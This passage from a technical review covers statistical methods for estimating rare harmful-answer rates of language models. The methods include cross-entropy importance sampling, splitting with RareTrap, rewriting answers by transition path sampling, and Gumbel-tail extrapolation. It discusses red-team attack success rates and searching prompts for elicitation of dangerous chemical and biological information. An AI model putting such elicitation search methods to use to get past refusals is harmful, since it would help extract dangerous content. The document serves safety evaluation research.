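2. Draw N prompts from Q, sample an answer to each, and keep the prompts that failed.
3. Refit Q to the failures. The new probability of value v in a slot is the total weight of the failures with that value, divided by the total weight of all failures.
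4. Move Q part of the way toward this fit, and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.
5. Mix in some of P, so that the final proposal is (1 − λ)Q + λP.
6. Draw fresh prompts from the final proposal and estimate μ from them.

The name refers to the quantity that step 3 minimizes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q* to Q. This is the average of ln(Q*(x)/Q(x)) over prompts drawn from Q*, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, explain that minimizing it is much like an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit and often has a simple formula for its solution, whereas minimizing the variance directly is generally hard. Step 3 weights the failures because they were drawn from Q, and the fit should reflect how common they are under P.

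Step 5 is Hesterberg's *defensive mixture*. Since the final proposal gives every prompt at least λ times its original probability, no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ at 10%, the largest possible weight is 10, and the variance is at most about ten times that of plain sampling. Hesterberg generally used values between 10% and 50%, choosing larger values when the rest of the proposal might be poor.

Hesterberg also advises against rescaling the weights to add up to 1 when the target is a small probability, although many users of importance sampling do so. In one test, which estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws, rescaling made the mean squared error about 60 times as large, so that it exceeded the error of plain sampling. The rescaled estimate depends heavily on the weights of draws that didn't fail, which the ordinary estimate ignores.

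The fresh sample in step 6 follows *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005). An evaluator can reuse the earlier draws without bias if each keeps the weight from its own round. But the draws then violate the usual confidence interval's assumption that samples are independent and come from one distribution.

### A test on arithmetic problems

Kim and colleagues applied the method to the math templates described earlier, where a single value could account for more than 80% of a model's failures. They used nine templates, and P gave every version of a template the same probability. They applied the method in the same way to two models with open weights, a Qwen math model and gpt-oss-20b, and to one closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

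The researchers ran ten rounds of fitting and moved Q a tenth of the way toward the new fit each time. They measured savings by dividing the number of prompts plain sampling needs for a given confidence interval by the number their method needs. A prompt counted as a failure if the majority vote over several answers was wrong. The table shows some of the results with λ at 10%.

| Model and problem | Failure rate with 16 votes | Savings with 4 votes | Savings with 8 votes | Savings with 16 votes |
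|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.095% | 1.1-fold | 2.8-fold | 156-fold |
| Qwen, fish with remoras | 0.061% | 3.7-fold | 6.5-fold | 16.4-fold |
| Gemini, fish with remoras | 0.033% | 1.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Qwen, popcorn | 4.5% | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Gemini, popcorn | 2.6% | 1.1-fold | 1.0-fold | 1.0-fold |

The 156-fold saving came from an extreme case. With 16 votes, nearly all of Gemini's failures on the fruit problem seem to have involved one multiplication, 35 × 43, which appears in one of every 540 versions. Gemini failed on about half of the versions that contain it. With fewer votes, one-off mistakes on other versions added to the failures from this consistent one, and most of the saving disappeared.

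Majority voting is a poor model of harmful answers because a user who asks a dangerous question gets a single answer, not the winner of a vote. Kim and colleagues warn that their method may work less well without voting. Even with four votes, the results ranged from a slight loss to a 6.4-fold saving.

The largest reduction in prompts also applies to a very precise estimate, with a relative standard error of about 0.3%. Safety evaluators would usually accept 10%, which plain sampling could achieve here with about 105,000 prompts. A 156-fold reduction would leave fewer than 700, too few to expect even one failure in the first round. Learning where the failures are takes just as many prompts when the evaluator needs less precision, so the possible reduction is smaller.

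Several choices in the experiment favor the method. Kim and colleagues excluded nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because they found no failures in 100,000 evaluations, although an evaluator most needs help with such combinations. The lowest rate they measured was 1.7 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 implied by "five nines" in their title. They also chose the best settings after seeing the results, from among those whose intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time, which an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate couldn't check.

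To save money, the researchers stored 16 to 40 answers to each version and drew from these repeatedly. Reusing answers is reasonable for comparing two sampling methods, but it can't reveal a failure that isn't among the stored answers. The researchers measured sampling effort in prompts, so a prompt with 16 votes would require 16 answers under either method.

They also reused the draws from the fitting rounds in the final estimates. Taking a fresh final sample would at most double the number of draws the method needs, and so at most halve the savings.

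### How scattered failures cap the savings

Even strongly clustered failures may allow only modest savings. Take a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, with 82% of the failures in a region that holds 2% of prompts and the rest scattered evenly. If half of Q's draws come from the region, failures there have a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and failures elsewhere have a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. Compared with plain sampling, the variance is about

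0.82 × 0.04 + 0.18 × 1.96 = 0.39

An estimate with a 10% standard error would then take about 390,000 answers instead of a million, a 2.6-fold reduction. At the Claude Fable 5.2 price used earlier, it would cost $4,600 instead of $12,000. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the scattered 18% of failures, which are about half as common under Q as they were before.

Taking only 23% of the draws from the region works best and reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 3.3. Taking 90% from it would make the variance 1.8 times that of plain sampling. Narrowing the region to the prompts that actually fail would reduce the samples needed further, but the scattered failures outside it would take as many samples to measure as before, which limits the reduction to a factor of 1/0.18, or about 5.6.

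Kim and colleagues' results fit this calculation. Their savings ranged from 2.4-fold to 5.4-fold for gpt-oss-20b on the golf-ball template, where the model's failures were similarly clustered.

### Rounds without failures

The cross-entropy method can't start learning until it finds a failure. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a first round of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of producing no failures. Kim and colleagues' algorithm then leaves Q unchanged and samples again, but ten such rounds have only about a 10% chance of finding a failure. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) says that the starting distribution must produce at least a few examples of the event. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also names the rarity of failures as a major challenge for the method.

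Kroese and colleagues avoid the problem by aiming at milder events first, which requires a score for how close each draw came to failing. De Boer and colleagues used this approach to estimate the probability that the shortest route through a network with five links of random length exceeds a certain length. Their program estimated this probability, about 1.3 in 100,000, with a 3% error in three seconds, while plain sampling took almost two hours to reach the same precision. For harmful answers, a grader's severity score could replace route length. Splitting relies on the same idea.

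False alarms can shift Q toward the wrong prompts. With the error rates in the earlier grader example, nearly all the answers flagged in the first round would be false alarms, so refitting would move Q toward prompts whose answers the grader wrongly flags. People can prevent this by checking the flagged answers before each refit. Importance sampling also doesn't correct the final estimate for false alarms, since on average it gives the rate at which the grader would flag answers under P.

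### A missed region

A small example shows how the precise underestimates that Arief and colleagues warn of can arise. Suppose a model fails only on two topics, A and B, each of which accounts for one prompt in a thousand. It answers 4% of prompts on topic A harmfully and 6% of those on topic B, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The first round happens to produce a single failure, on topic A. Later rounds then produce many more on that topic, and the final proposal draws 90% of its prompts from topic A and the other 10% from P.

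The evaluator draws 10,000 prompts from this proposal. About 360 of the answers on topic A are harmful, and each has a weight of about 0.0011. But the sample contains only about one prompt on topic B, and there is a 94% chance that it contains no harmful answers on that topic. In that case the estimated rate is about 4 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.6 to 4.4, even though the true rate is 10 in 100,000.

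The other 6% of the time, the sample includes a failure on topic B, which has a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 104 in 100,000. The estimates average out to the true rate, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. If the evaluator had not mixed in P, the sample could never have included a failure on topic B, and even the average estimate would have been too low.

Failures are 360 times as common in this sample as under plain sampling, so a high failure count doesn't show that a proposal is good. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the same warning about reweighting answers. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), separate regions of failure are also known to make the cross-entropy method unstable. One reason is that a proposal that fills each slot separately can't represent which values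 occur together. If a model fails on 35 × 43 and on 20 × 17, half the draws from a Q that learns all four numbers will be 35 × 17 or 20 × 43.

Kroese and colleagues report a similar underestimate in a problem with 80 random parts. The true probability was about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. The cross-entropy method, using milder events as intermediate steps, typically gave 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%, so the result was more than five estimated standard errors too low.

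### Checks that miss the problem

Users of importance sampling often report an *effective sample size*, which measures how evenly the weights are spread:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the example with two topics, the effective sample size is about 1,000 for the 10,000 draws. This number measures how well the proposal covers P as a whole, so an acceptable value doesn't show that the proposal covers the failures well. Plain sampling gets the maximum of 10,000 even when it finds no failures. If the evaluator counts only the failures, the effective sample size is 360 out of 360, also the maximum, because all the failures found are on topic A and have the same weight. Failures on topic B don't affect either number until one of them is sampled.

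The estimated variance has the same weakness. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that someone who stops sampling once the estimated variance is small will probably stop by some fixed sample size, however hard the problem is. They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total instead, and taking a share below 1% as a sign that the sample is large enough. In the example the largest share is about 0.1%, so the estimate passes this check too. Chatterjee and Diaconis give their own counterexample, in which half of the target distribution is on a single point that the sample will probably miss.

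Repeating the whole procedure from the start is a better check. If each run's first failure determines which topic it learns, five runs have only about a 9% chance of all learning the same one, so the evaluator would usually see different results and know that something was wrong. But matching results don't prove that the proposal is complete, since every run could miss a topic whose failures are hard to find from P.

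### How many samples it takes

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show how the required number of samples depends on the proposal. Let P_F be the distribution of failing prompts, which is P restricted to the draws that fail. The required number is roughly

n ≈ exp(D), where D is the average of ln(P_F(x)/Q(x)) over prompts drawn from P_F

Under plain sampling, the ratio P_F(x)/Q(x) is 1/μ for every failure, so n is about 1/μ. If the proposal equals P_F, D is zero and one sample is enough.

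This formula is accurate when the logarithm of the ratio is similar for nearly all failures. In the example with two topics, the ratio is about 11 for failures on topic A and 100,000 for those on topic B. The formula gives about 2,600 samples, yet 10,000 were far too few. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the exact condition is for n to be much larger than the ratio for nearly all failures. Here that means many more than 100,000 samples. Plain sampling has a ratio of 10,000, so the learned proposal needs about ten times as many samples.

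Beh and colleagues also point out a simpler requirement, that the sample must contain many failures, which an evaluator can check by counting them. The exact condition depends on where all the failures are, so nobody can check it without knowing what the evaluation is trying to find out.

### Prompts written in ordinary language

Real users don't fill in templates, so an evaluator who wants realistic prompts needs another source with known probabilities. The simplest is a fixed list, such as 100,000 real conversations. P can give each conversation a probability of 1 in 100,000, and Q can give higher probabilities to those about weapons, self-harm or anything else that seems risky. Every weight is still known, and the estimated rate is the rate for that list.

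The evaluator can get prompts that aren't on a list by using a generator that picks a topic, a tone and a language at random, then has a language model write the prompt. If Q changes only how often the generator picks each topic, the weight is P(topic)/Q(topic). The probability of the text cancels because the same model writes it in the same way under both distributions. The writing model can therefore be closed, but the proposal can only favor whole topics, not particular wordings.

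To favor particular wordings, the evaluator has to change how the prompt-writing model generates text and compute the probability of each complete prompt under both P and Q. An open-weight writing model makes this possible without extra access to the target. Long prompts make it difficult because small errors in Q multiply from token to token. If P_F(x)/Q(x) grows by an average factor of 1.1 per token, the evaluator needs about three samples for prompts of ten tokens and 190 million for prompts of 200, by Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula. Mixing P into Q would keep the weights bounded, but the method might then do no better than plain sampling.

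### Red-teaming successes

Red-teamers look for prompts that make a model misbehave, often adjusting each attempt after reading the last answer. If 30 of their 100 prompts get harmful answers, the attack success rate is 30%. This isn't an estimate of the failure rate under P, and it can't be reweighted into one, because nobody knows Q(x), the probability that the red-teamers would write a given prompt x. Users might send such prompts every day or almost never. The harmful answers still prove that the model can fail and show how.

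Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a red-team exercise that finds no failures doesn't limit the failure rate under P either, without an assumption linking the two distributions. Test prompts can differ greatly from ordinary ones. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Real attackers' prompts might be closer to the test sets, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such prompts to check this.

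The number of attempts can also mislead. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, Kaur counts them as a single trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor drawn from one distribution. A failed trial can still be informative if the evaluator knows how often the same procedure succeeds on other models. If it succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed trial divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, but it doesn't give an estimate of the model's failure rate.

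Red-teamers' findings can still help an evaluator estimate that rate by suggesting which topics, phrasings or languages to favor in the first round of the cross-entropy method. The evaluator then draws prompts from a generator with known probabilities, so the weights correct for this preference. The first round will find some failures if the red-teamers were right about where they are. If they were wrong, the share of P in the mixture limits how much worse the estimate gets.

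## Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of likelier steps toward it. Like the cross-entropy method when it aims at milder events first, it needs a score for how close each answer came to failing. Suppose a grader scores each answer's severity from 0 to 100, and a score of 90 or higher counts as a failure. If one answer in ten reaches 20, one in ten of those reaches 45, one in ten of those reaches 70, and one in ten of those reaches 90, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator can estimate this rate by measuring four probabilities of about a tenth instead of measuring it directly.

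With thresholds L₁ to L_m, where L_m marks a failure, the failure rate is

μ = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_m | score ≥ L_(m−1))

The idea goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. In 2001, the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published *subset simulation*, the version that evaluators now apply to language models.

### From one threshold to the next

The evaluator picks a sample size N and a share p₀ of draws that should pass each threshold, usually a tenth. The steps are:

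1. Draw N prompts from the reference distribution and score an answer to each.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the top tenth reach. Keep those prompts and drop the rest.
3. Make a small random change to a surviving prompt and score the answer to the new version. If the score passes the threshold, move to the new prompt. If not, stay at the old one and count it again. Continue from each survivor until there are N draws again.
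4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new draws until at least a tenth of them are failures.

If this takes m − 1 intermediate thresholds, and n_F of the last N draws are failures, the estimate is

μ̂ = p₀^(m−1) × n_F / N

Step 3 is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, in which each draw is a modified copy of the one before. The changes have to account for the reference distribution, or the draws would drift toward prompts that users rarely send. The usual way to prevent this is the Metropolis rule, which rejects some changes that lead to less probable prompts.

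With N at 1,000, each intermediate threshold requires 900 new answers, because the evaluator has already scored the 100 survivors. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes five thresholds and 5,500 answers in total. If the draws were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 19 million answers to match it. But successive draws resemble one another, so the real error is larger. The simplest way to measure it is to repeat the procedure several times.

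Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They tested image classifiers and a network that steers aircraft away from collisions. For a classifier, they took the highest score the network gave to any wrong category and subtracted its score for the right one. This difference rises smoothly as the image changes and reaches zero when the network makes a mistake. Computing it requires the network's raw outputs, though, so an evaluator who can only sample from a language model has to find a score in the text instead.

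If a network never fails, the procedure would run forever, with thresholds that keep getting closer to failure. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum, and report zero. This zero is weaker than the 3/n limit from plain sampling that finds no failures, because the true rate could still be above the minimum if the search missed some failures.

### RareTrap

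Splitting needs a known distribution of prompts and a way to change a prompt slightly, and ordinary text makes both awkward. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, get both from random numbers. Their method, RareTrap, starts with a vector z of 200 numbers from the standard normal distribution and turns it into a prompt of 40 tokens. For this it borrows the *embeddings* of a small open model such as Qwen3-0.6B, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The point for position ℓ in the prompt is

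e_ℓ = c + S Q R_ℓ z

Here c is the average embedding, R_ℓ is a random rotation for position ℓ, Q maps the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and S stretches the result to match the spread of real embeddings. The program picks the token whose embedding is nearest to e_ℓ. It draws the random matrices once and keeps them fixed, so the same z always gives the same prompt.

To change a prompt, RareTrap nudges each of the 200 numbers and applies the Metropolis rule to keep them normally distributed. The target model receives only the finished text, so it can be a closed commercial model with a different vocabulary.

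Eshra and colleagues mainly studied excessively long answers, which waste computing power and can tie up a service. They scored severity by the number of tokens in the answer. They tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 1,000 draws per step. The last column of the table shows how many over-long answers the same number of plain samples would contain on average if the estimate is right.

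| Model and reasoning effort | Tokens that count as too long | Estimated probability | Queries | Expected hits from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 1.31 × 10⁻² | 1,900 | 25 |

For Claude at medium effort, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 233 of the last 1,000 draws passed 6,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.233. If the draws were independent, its relative standard error would be 17%. Plain sampling would need about 140,000 answers for the same precision, so splitting reduced the number of answers needed by at most a factor of 38. The reduction was small for GPT-5.4, because 25 hits from plain sampling would already give an error of about 20%.

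In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen nothing. An evaluator can't measure the length of such an answer from its text and also needs the token count that the API reports. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. If blocked prompts never lead to long answers, the rate of long answers among prompts that get through is almost four times the figure in the table.

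The commercial models also answered with some randomness, while the open models used greedy decoding. Splitting can handle this randomness if each prompt keeps the score of its first answer. The estimate then accounts for randomness in both the prompts and the answers, as the failure rate μ does.

### Checks against plain sampling

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four settings, two with over-long answers and two with answers that repeat themselves endlessly. They ran RareTrap five times in each setting. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell inside plain sampling's 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, as did most of the individual estimates.

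This is good evidence that the method works when failures are common enough for plain sampling to measure. The researchers claim accuracy only within the range of those four comparisons and say that much smaller estimates remain unvalidated. Checking the Claude figure to within 10% would take about 430,000 plain samples.

### Artificial prompts

RareTrap's prompts are strings of tokens chosen using the geometry of a model's embeddings, rather than real users' questions. Eshra and colleagues say its probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. They recommend using the same embedding model for all targets when comparing them. With Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings, the share of prompts with over-long answers ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning among the ten open-weight models.

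The choice of embedding model can change the estimate by a factor of nearly 60. Nemotron-Nano-9B gave over-long answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings and 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Each embedding model defines its own reference distribution, so neither choice is wrong.

The estimate also depends on the other settings. For Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings, lengthening the prompts from 20 tokens to 80 lowered it from 1% to 0.086%. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to use the same embeddings, prompt length and number of random numbers for both.

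### Tied scores

The estimator assumes that exactly a tenth of the draws pass each threshold. If 50 draws tie at the threshold, as many as 15% may pass, but the formula still multiplies by 0.1, so the estimate is too low. Ties occur because different answers can have the same length and many values of z lead to the same prompt.

For example, when Eshra and colleagues cut the number of random numbers from 200 to 100 for Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens. At least 90% of the draws in the second step must therefore have had exactly 275 tokens. Every draw in that step passed the repeated threshold, so a factor of 0.1 for the step would have been ten times too small. The run used 5,500 queries, and the paper gives no estimate for it.

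Webb and colleagues' version multiplies by the share that actually passes, which removes this error. It can't make a stalled search move, though.

### Why length works and refusals don't

Splitting suits answer length because length can increase gradually. In one test on Nemotron-Nano-9B, the median answer grew from 375 tokens in the first step to 739 in the second and 4,159 in the third. Evidently, prompts that produce slightly rambling answers have similar prompts that produce longer ones.

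Splitting can work even when the score rises unevenly. In this test the thresholds were 637 and 1,267 tokens, and the next was the target of 20,000. Once an answer fails to stop, it tends to run to whatever limit the evaluator sets. Raising the target from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens lowered the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only from 16% to 11.5%. Splitting had to find the prompts that draw rambling answers, some of which never ended.

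Refusals usually offer no such path. Suppose 99% of a model's answers to dangerous requests are flat refusals with a severity of zero. The top tenth then consists mostly of zeros, so the threshold is zero and every answer passes it. The surviving prompts are no closer to producing a harmful answer than the ones the evaluator started with, so the search is random. A finer grading scale doesn't help if the answers don't differ.

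The ideal score for a partly written answer would be the probability that it ends up harmful. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that before the first token, this score is the probability the evaluator is trying to estimate. A practical method therefore needs a substitute, such as a count of words that suggest dangerous content. The substitute helps only if partial answers with higher scores are more likely to end up harmful. A refusal that names dangerous chemicals would score high on the word count but might never turn into a harmful answer.

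Even a good score can miss failures whose neighboring prompts show no sign of them. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts. Half of these failures can be reached through prompts with gradually rising scores, and the other half come from isolated prompts whose neighbors all get ordinary refusals. In 95% of runs, the first 1,000 draws include none of the isolated prompts. Small changes to the draws will then almost never find one, and the estimate will be about 1 in 20,000. In the other 5%, a single isolated failure passes every threshold and is copied more at each step, so the estimate is about 1 in 1,000. As in the importance-sampling example with two topics, the estimates average out to the true rate, but nearly every one is wrong by a factor of two or more.

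*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead uses the model's internal activations to split the rare event into steps. Activations vary smoothly, but reading them requires access to the model's weights.

### Rewriting the end of an answer

RareTrap searches over prompts. For a single prompt whose harmful answers are rare, an evaluator can search over answers in a similar way. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from chemistry called *transition path sampling*. It cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and decides whether to keep the result. For answers of fixed length, the probability of keeping it is

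min(1, exp(b × (new score − old score)))

where b sets how strongly the search favors high scores. If lengths vary, the exponential also needs a factor of old length divided by new length.

In a talk on the paper, Dorman and colleagues used the prompt "The sky is" as an example and scored the text by how hard it is to read. The answer "blue and cloudy. What day is it?" scores −3.86. Rewriting it to "blue, radiant and dazzling" raises the score to 2.26, so the method always keeps the change. The next rewrite changes "dazzling" to "cloudy" and lowers the score to 0.91. With b at 0.1, the method would still keep this answer 87% of the time.

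The search runs at a series of increasing values of b instead of using hard thresholds. Each value makes high scores more common than the last. A standard statistical method uses the overlap between answers from neighboring values to work out how much each b increased the frequency of high scores. Reweighting the answers then recovers the original probabilities.

### Whether text is all the access it needs

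Dorman and colleagues write that their approach "needs only completions" and works through standard APIs. The mathematics supports the first claim. A Metropolis rule normally compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, but these cancel because the model itself writes each new ending, so only the scores remain. Of the two scores in their experiments, the readability score needs only text, but the log-probability of the answer requires token probabilities.

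The evaluator still needs prefilling to make the model continue from the cut. Without it, the evaluator can only rewrite an answer by sampling a completely new one, so the method has no advantage over plain sampling. Most evaluators now have sample-only access, which is slightly less than the method needs. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't accept prefilled answers, so the method can't run on that model through the public API. Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because the evaluator would have to cut and restart reasoning that may be hidden.

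### The gain and a failed replication on rarer events

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They had it continue a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens and estimated how often the result would be very hard to read. They used about 8 million rewritten answers for each score, which took roughly as many tokens as the 4.2 million plain samples they drew for comparison.

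In the talk, the researchers reported probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million sampled answers, and called this a 10⁸-fold improvement over plain sampling. The paper puts the number of answers at eight million, which makes the gain closer to 10⁷. Plain sampling can't be used to check a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, because it would take about 100 trillion answers to produce one hit. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full value, and in the paper the researchers conclude only that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

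The text that scored as hardest to read was nonsense. One answer named a character "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" more than 50 times. Long words raise the readability score, and repeating a syllable was the easiest way to make them. A search guided by a grader's severity score could just as easily find answers that the grader wrongly scores as severe.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested the method by estimating how likely GPT-2 Small was to write a particular token somewhere in a ten-token answer, where the true probability was known. The score was based on the probability the model gave that token while writing the answer. With 128,000 answers per event, the method estimated a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ as 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, and one of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ as 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. For three rarer events, with probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, it found no examples and returned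 zero. According to the paper, this can happen even when separate runs agree, which is the standard check.

The method may still be able to reach such events, because the test used about a sixtieth as many answers as the original experiment and the same untuned values of b for every event. Those values were probably too low, since they made the most common event less than twice as frequent as in plain sampling. But an evaluator who doesn't know the true probability would have the same trouble choosing them, and would see only an estimate of zero and a passed check.

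Refusals are likely to be harder still, because a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses. In a 300-token answer, a random cut falls within the first five tokens less than 2% of the time. The other rewrites change only how the refusal ends. Dorman and colleagues' algorithm never redraws the first token, so a run that starts with "I can't" will always start with "I". An evaluator could allow earlier cuts, but the model would still sample the new opening with its usual probabilities. If it opens with instructions instead of a refusal one time in 10,000, the search finds that opening no faster than plain sampling does.

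## Extrapolating to larger deployments with extreme-value theory

Importance sampling and splitting both need to produce failures, or near misses, before they can estimate how common failures are. An evaluator can instead measure the risk of each test prompt, see how quickly the risk rises toward the worst prompts in the set, and extrapolate that trend to the number of prompts a deployed model will receive. This method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to plan for floods larger than any on record. Some other methods extrapolate along a path between two models.

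### Three families of extremes

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, after being shifted and rescaled by amounts that depend only on n, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, and that distribution isn't a single point, it must belong to one of three families. The Gumbel family covers tails that fall off about as fast as an exponential curve, the Fréchet family covers heavier tails, and most distributions with a hard upper bound lead to the Weibull family.

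A matching result describes all the scores above a high threshold u. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives it in a form equivalent to

P(score > u + y, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets the shape. The tail is Fréchet if ξ is positive, Weibull if ξ is negative, and Gumbel if ξ = 0, where the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). The shape matters more the further an evaluator extrapolates. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 scores above the threshold and σ is 1.

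| Shape ξ | Points above the threshold that 1 prompt in 100,000 exceeds | Points above the threshold that 1 prompt in 10 million exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 |

The theorem requires independent draws from a single distribution, so it doesn't cover prompts that users copy from one another or a mix of prompts that changes over time. For some distributions, such as the number of coin flips before the first head, the distribution of the maximum never settles into a limit, because the gaps between whole numbers don't shrink as n grows. The theorem also describes only the limit as n grows. It doesn't give the number of prompts needed for that limit to be a good approximation, and a test set may have too few.

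### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Jones and colleagues apply the theory to elicitation probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, so they first stretch the scale with the transformation

ψ = −log(−log p)

which uses natural logarithms. It has no upper limit, since ψ grows without bound as p approaches 1. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p(x) for each of m test prompts and convert it to ψ.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the survival probability S of each, which is the share of all prompts that would score higher. For the i-th highest score, this is about i/(m + 1).
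3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line is the Gumbel case, in which log S falls in proportion to the score. To get the forecast, set S to 1/n. Then −log n = aψ + b, so the score is

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The formula printed in Jones and colleagues' paper has log n − b in the numerator, which doesn't follow from the line above it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the version with the plus sign.

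Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the tenth worst has one of 1 in a million, and the ten scores lie close to a line with a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51 and the forecast score is

Q = −(11.51 − 19.52) / (−5.68) = −1.41

This is a probability of 1.7%. With the misprinted sign, the forecast would be 99.6%.

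| One prompt in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 10 million | −0.60 | 16% |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 45% |

The first two rows describe the test set, and the rest are extrapolated. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is two-thirds here. The worst of n prompts exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so the forecast is slightly below the typical worst case.

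With only ten points, chance can also make the line's slope wrong. The line typically rises about a third too fast or too slowly, and if it still passes through the highest score, the forecast for 100,000 prompts becomes 4.4% or 0.5%.

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel case by analogy with language model training. When developers train a model for longer, the logarithm of its average prediction error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so −log p for the worst prompt might fall in the same way. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but experiments are needed to test it.

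### Forecasts for dangerous substances

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training turned each question into 100,000 different prompts. The researchers removed prompts that contained the answer's key word, since a real attacker wouldn't know it.

For each prompt, they measured the probability that the target model would answer with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They split the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set.

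The baseline was a log-normal fit, which assumes that ψ is normally distributed, with the mean and standard deviation of all the test scores. The Gumbel-tail forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Increasing the test set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error of the Gumbel-tail forecasts by 0.68 powers of ten, but that of the log-normal fit by only 0.08.

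Overall, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The evaluator can't tell whether a given forecast is close or wrong by a factor of thousands.

The paper's introduction gives a better figure for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, with 86% falling within a factor of ten. With 100,000 prompts per question, each combination of substance and model provides only one such pair of prompt sets, so this percentage comes from at most 76 forecasts.

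### Frequency, aggregate risk and misaligned actions

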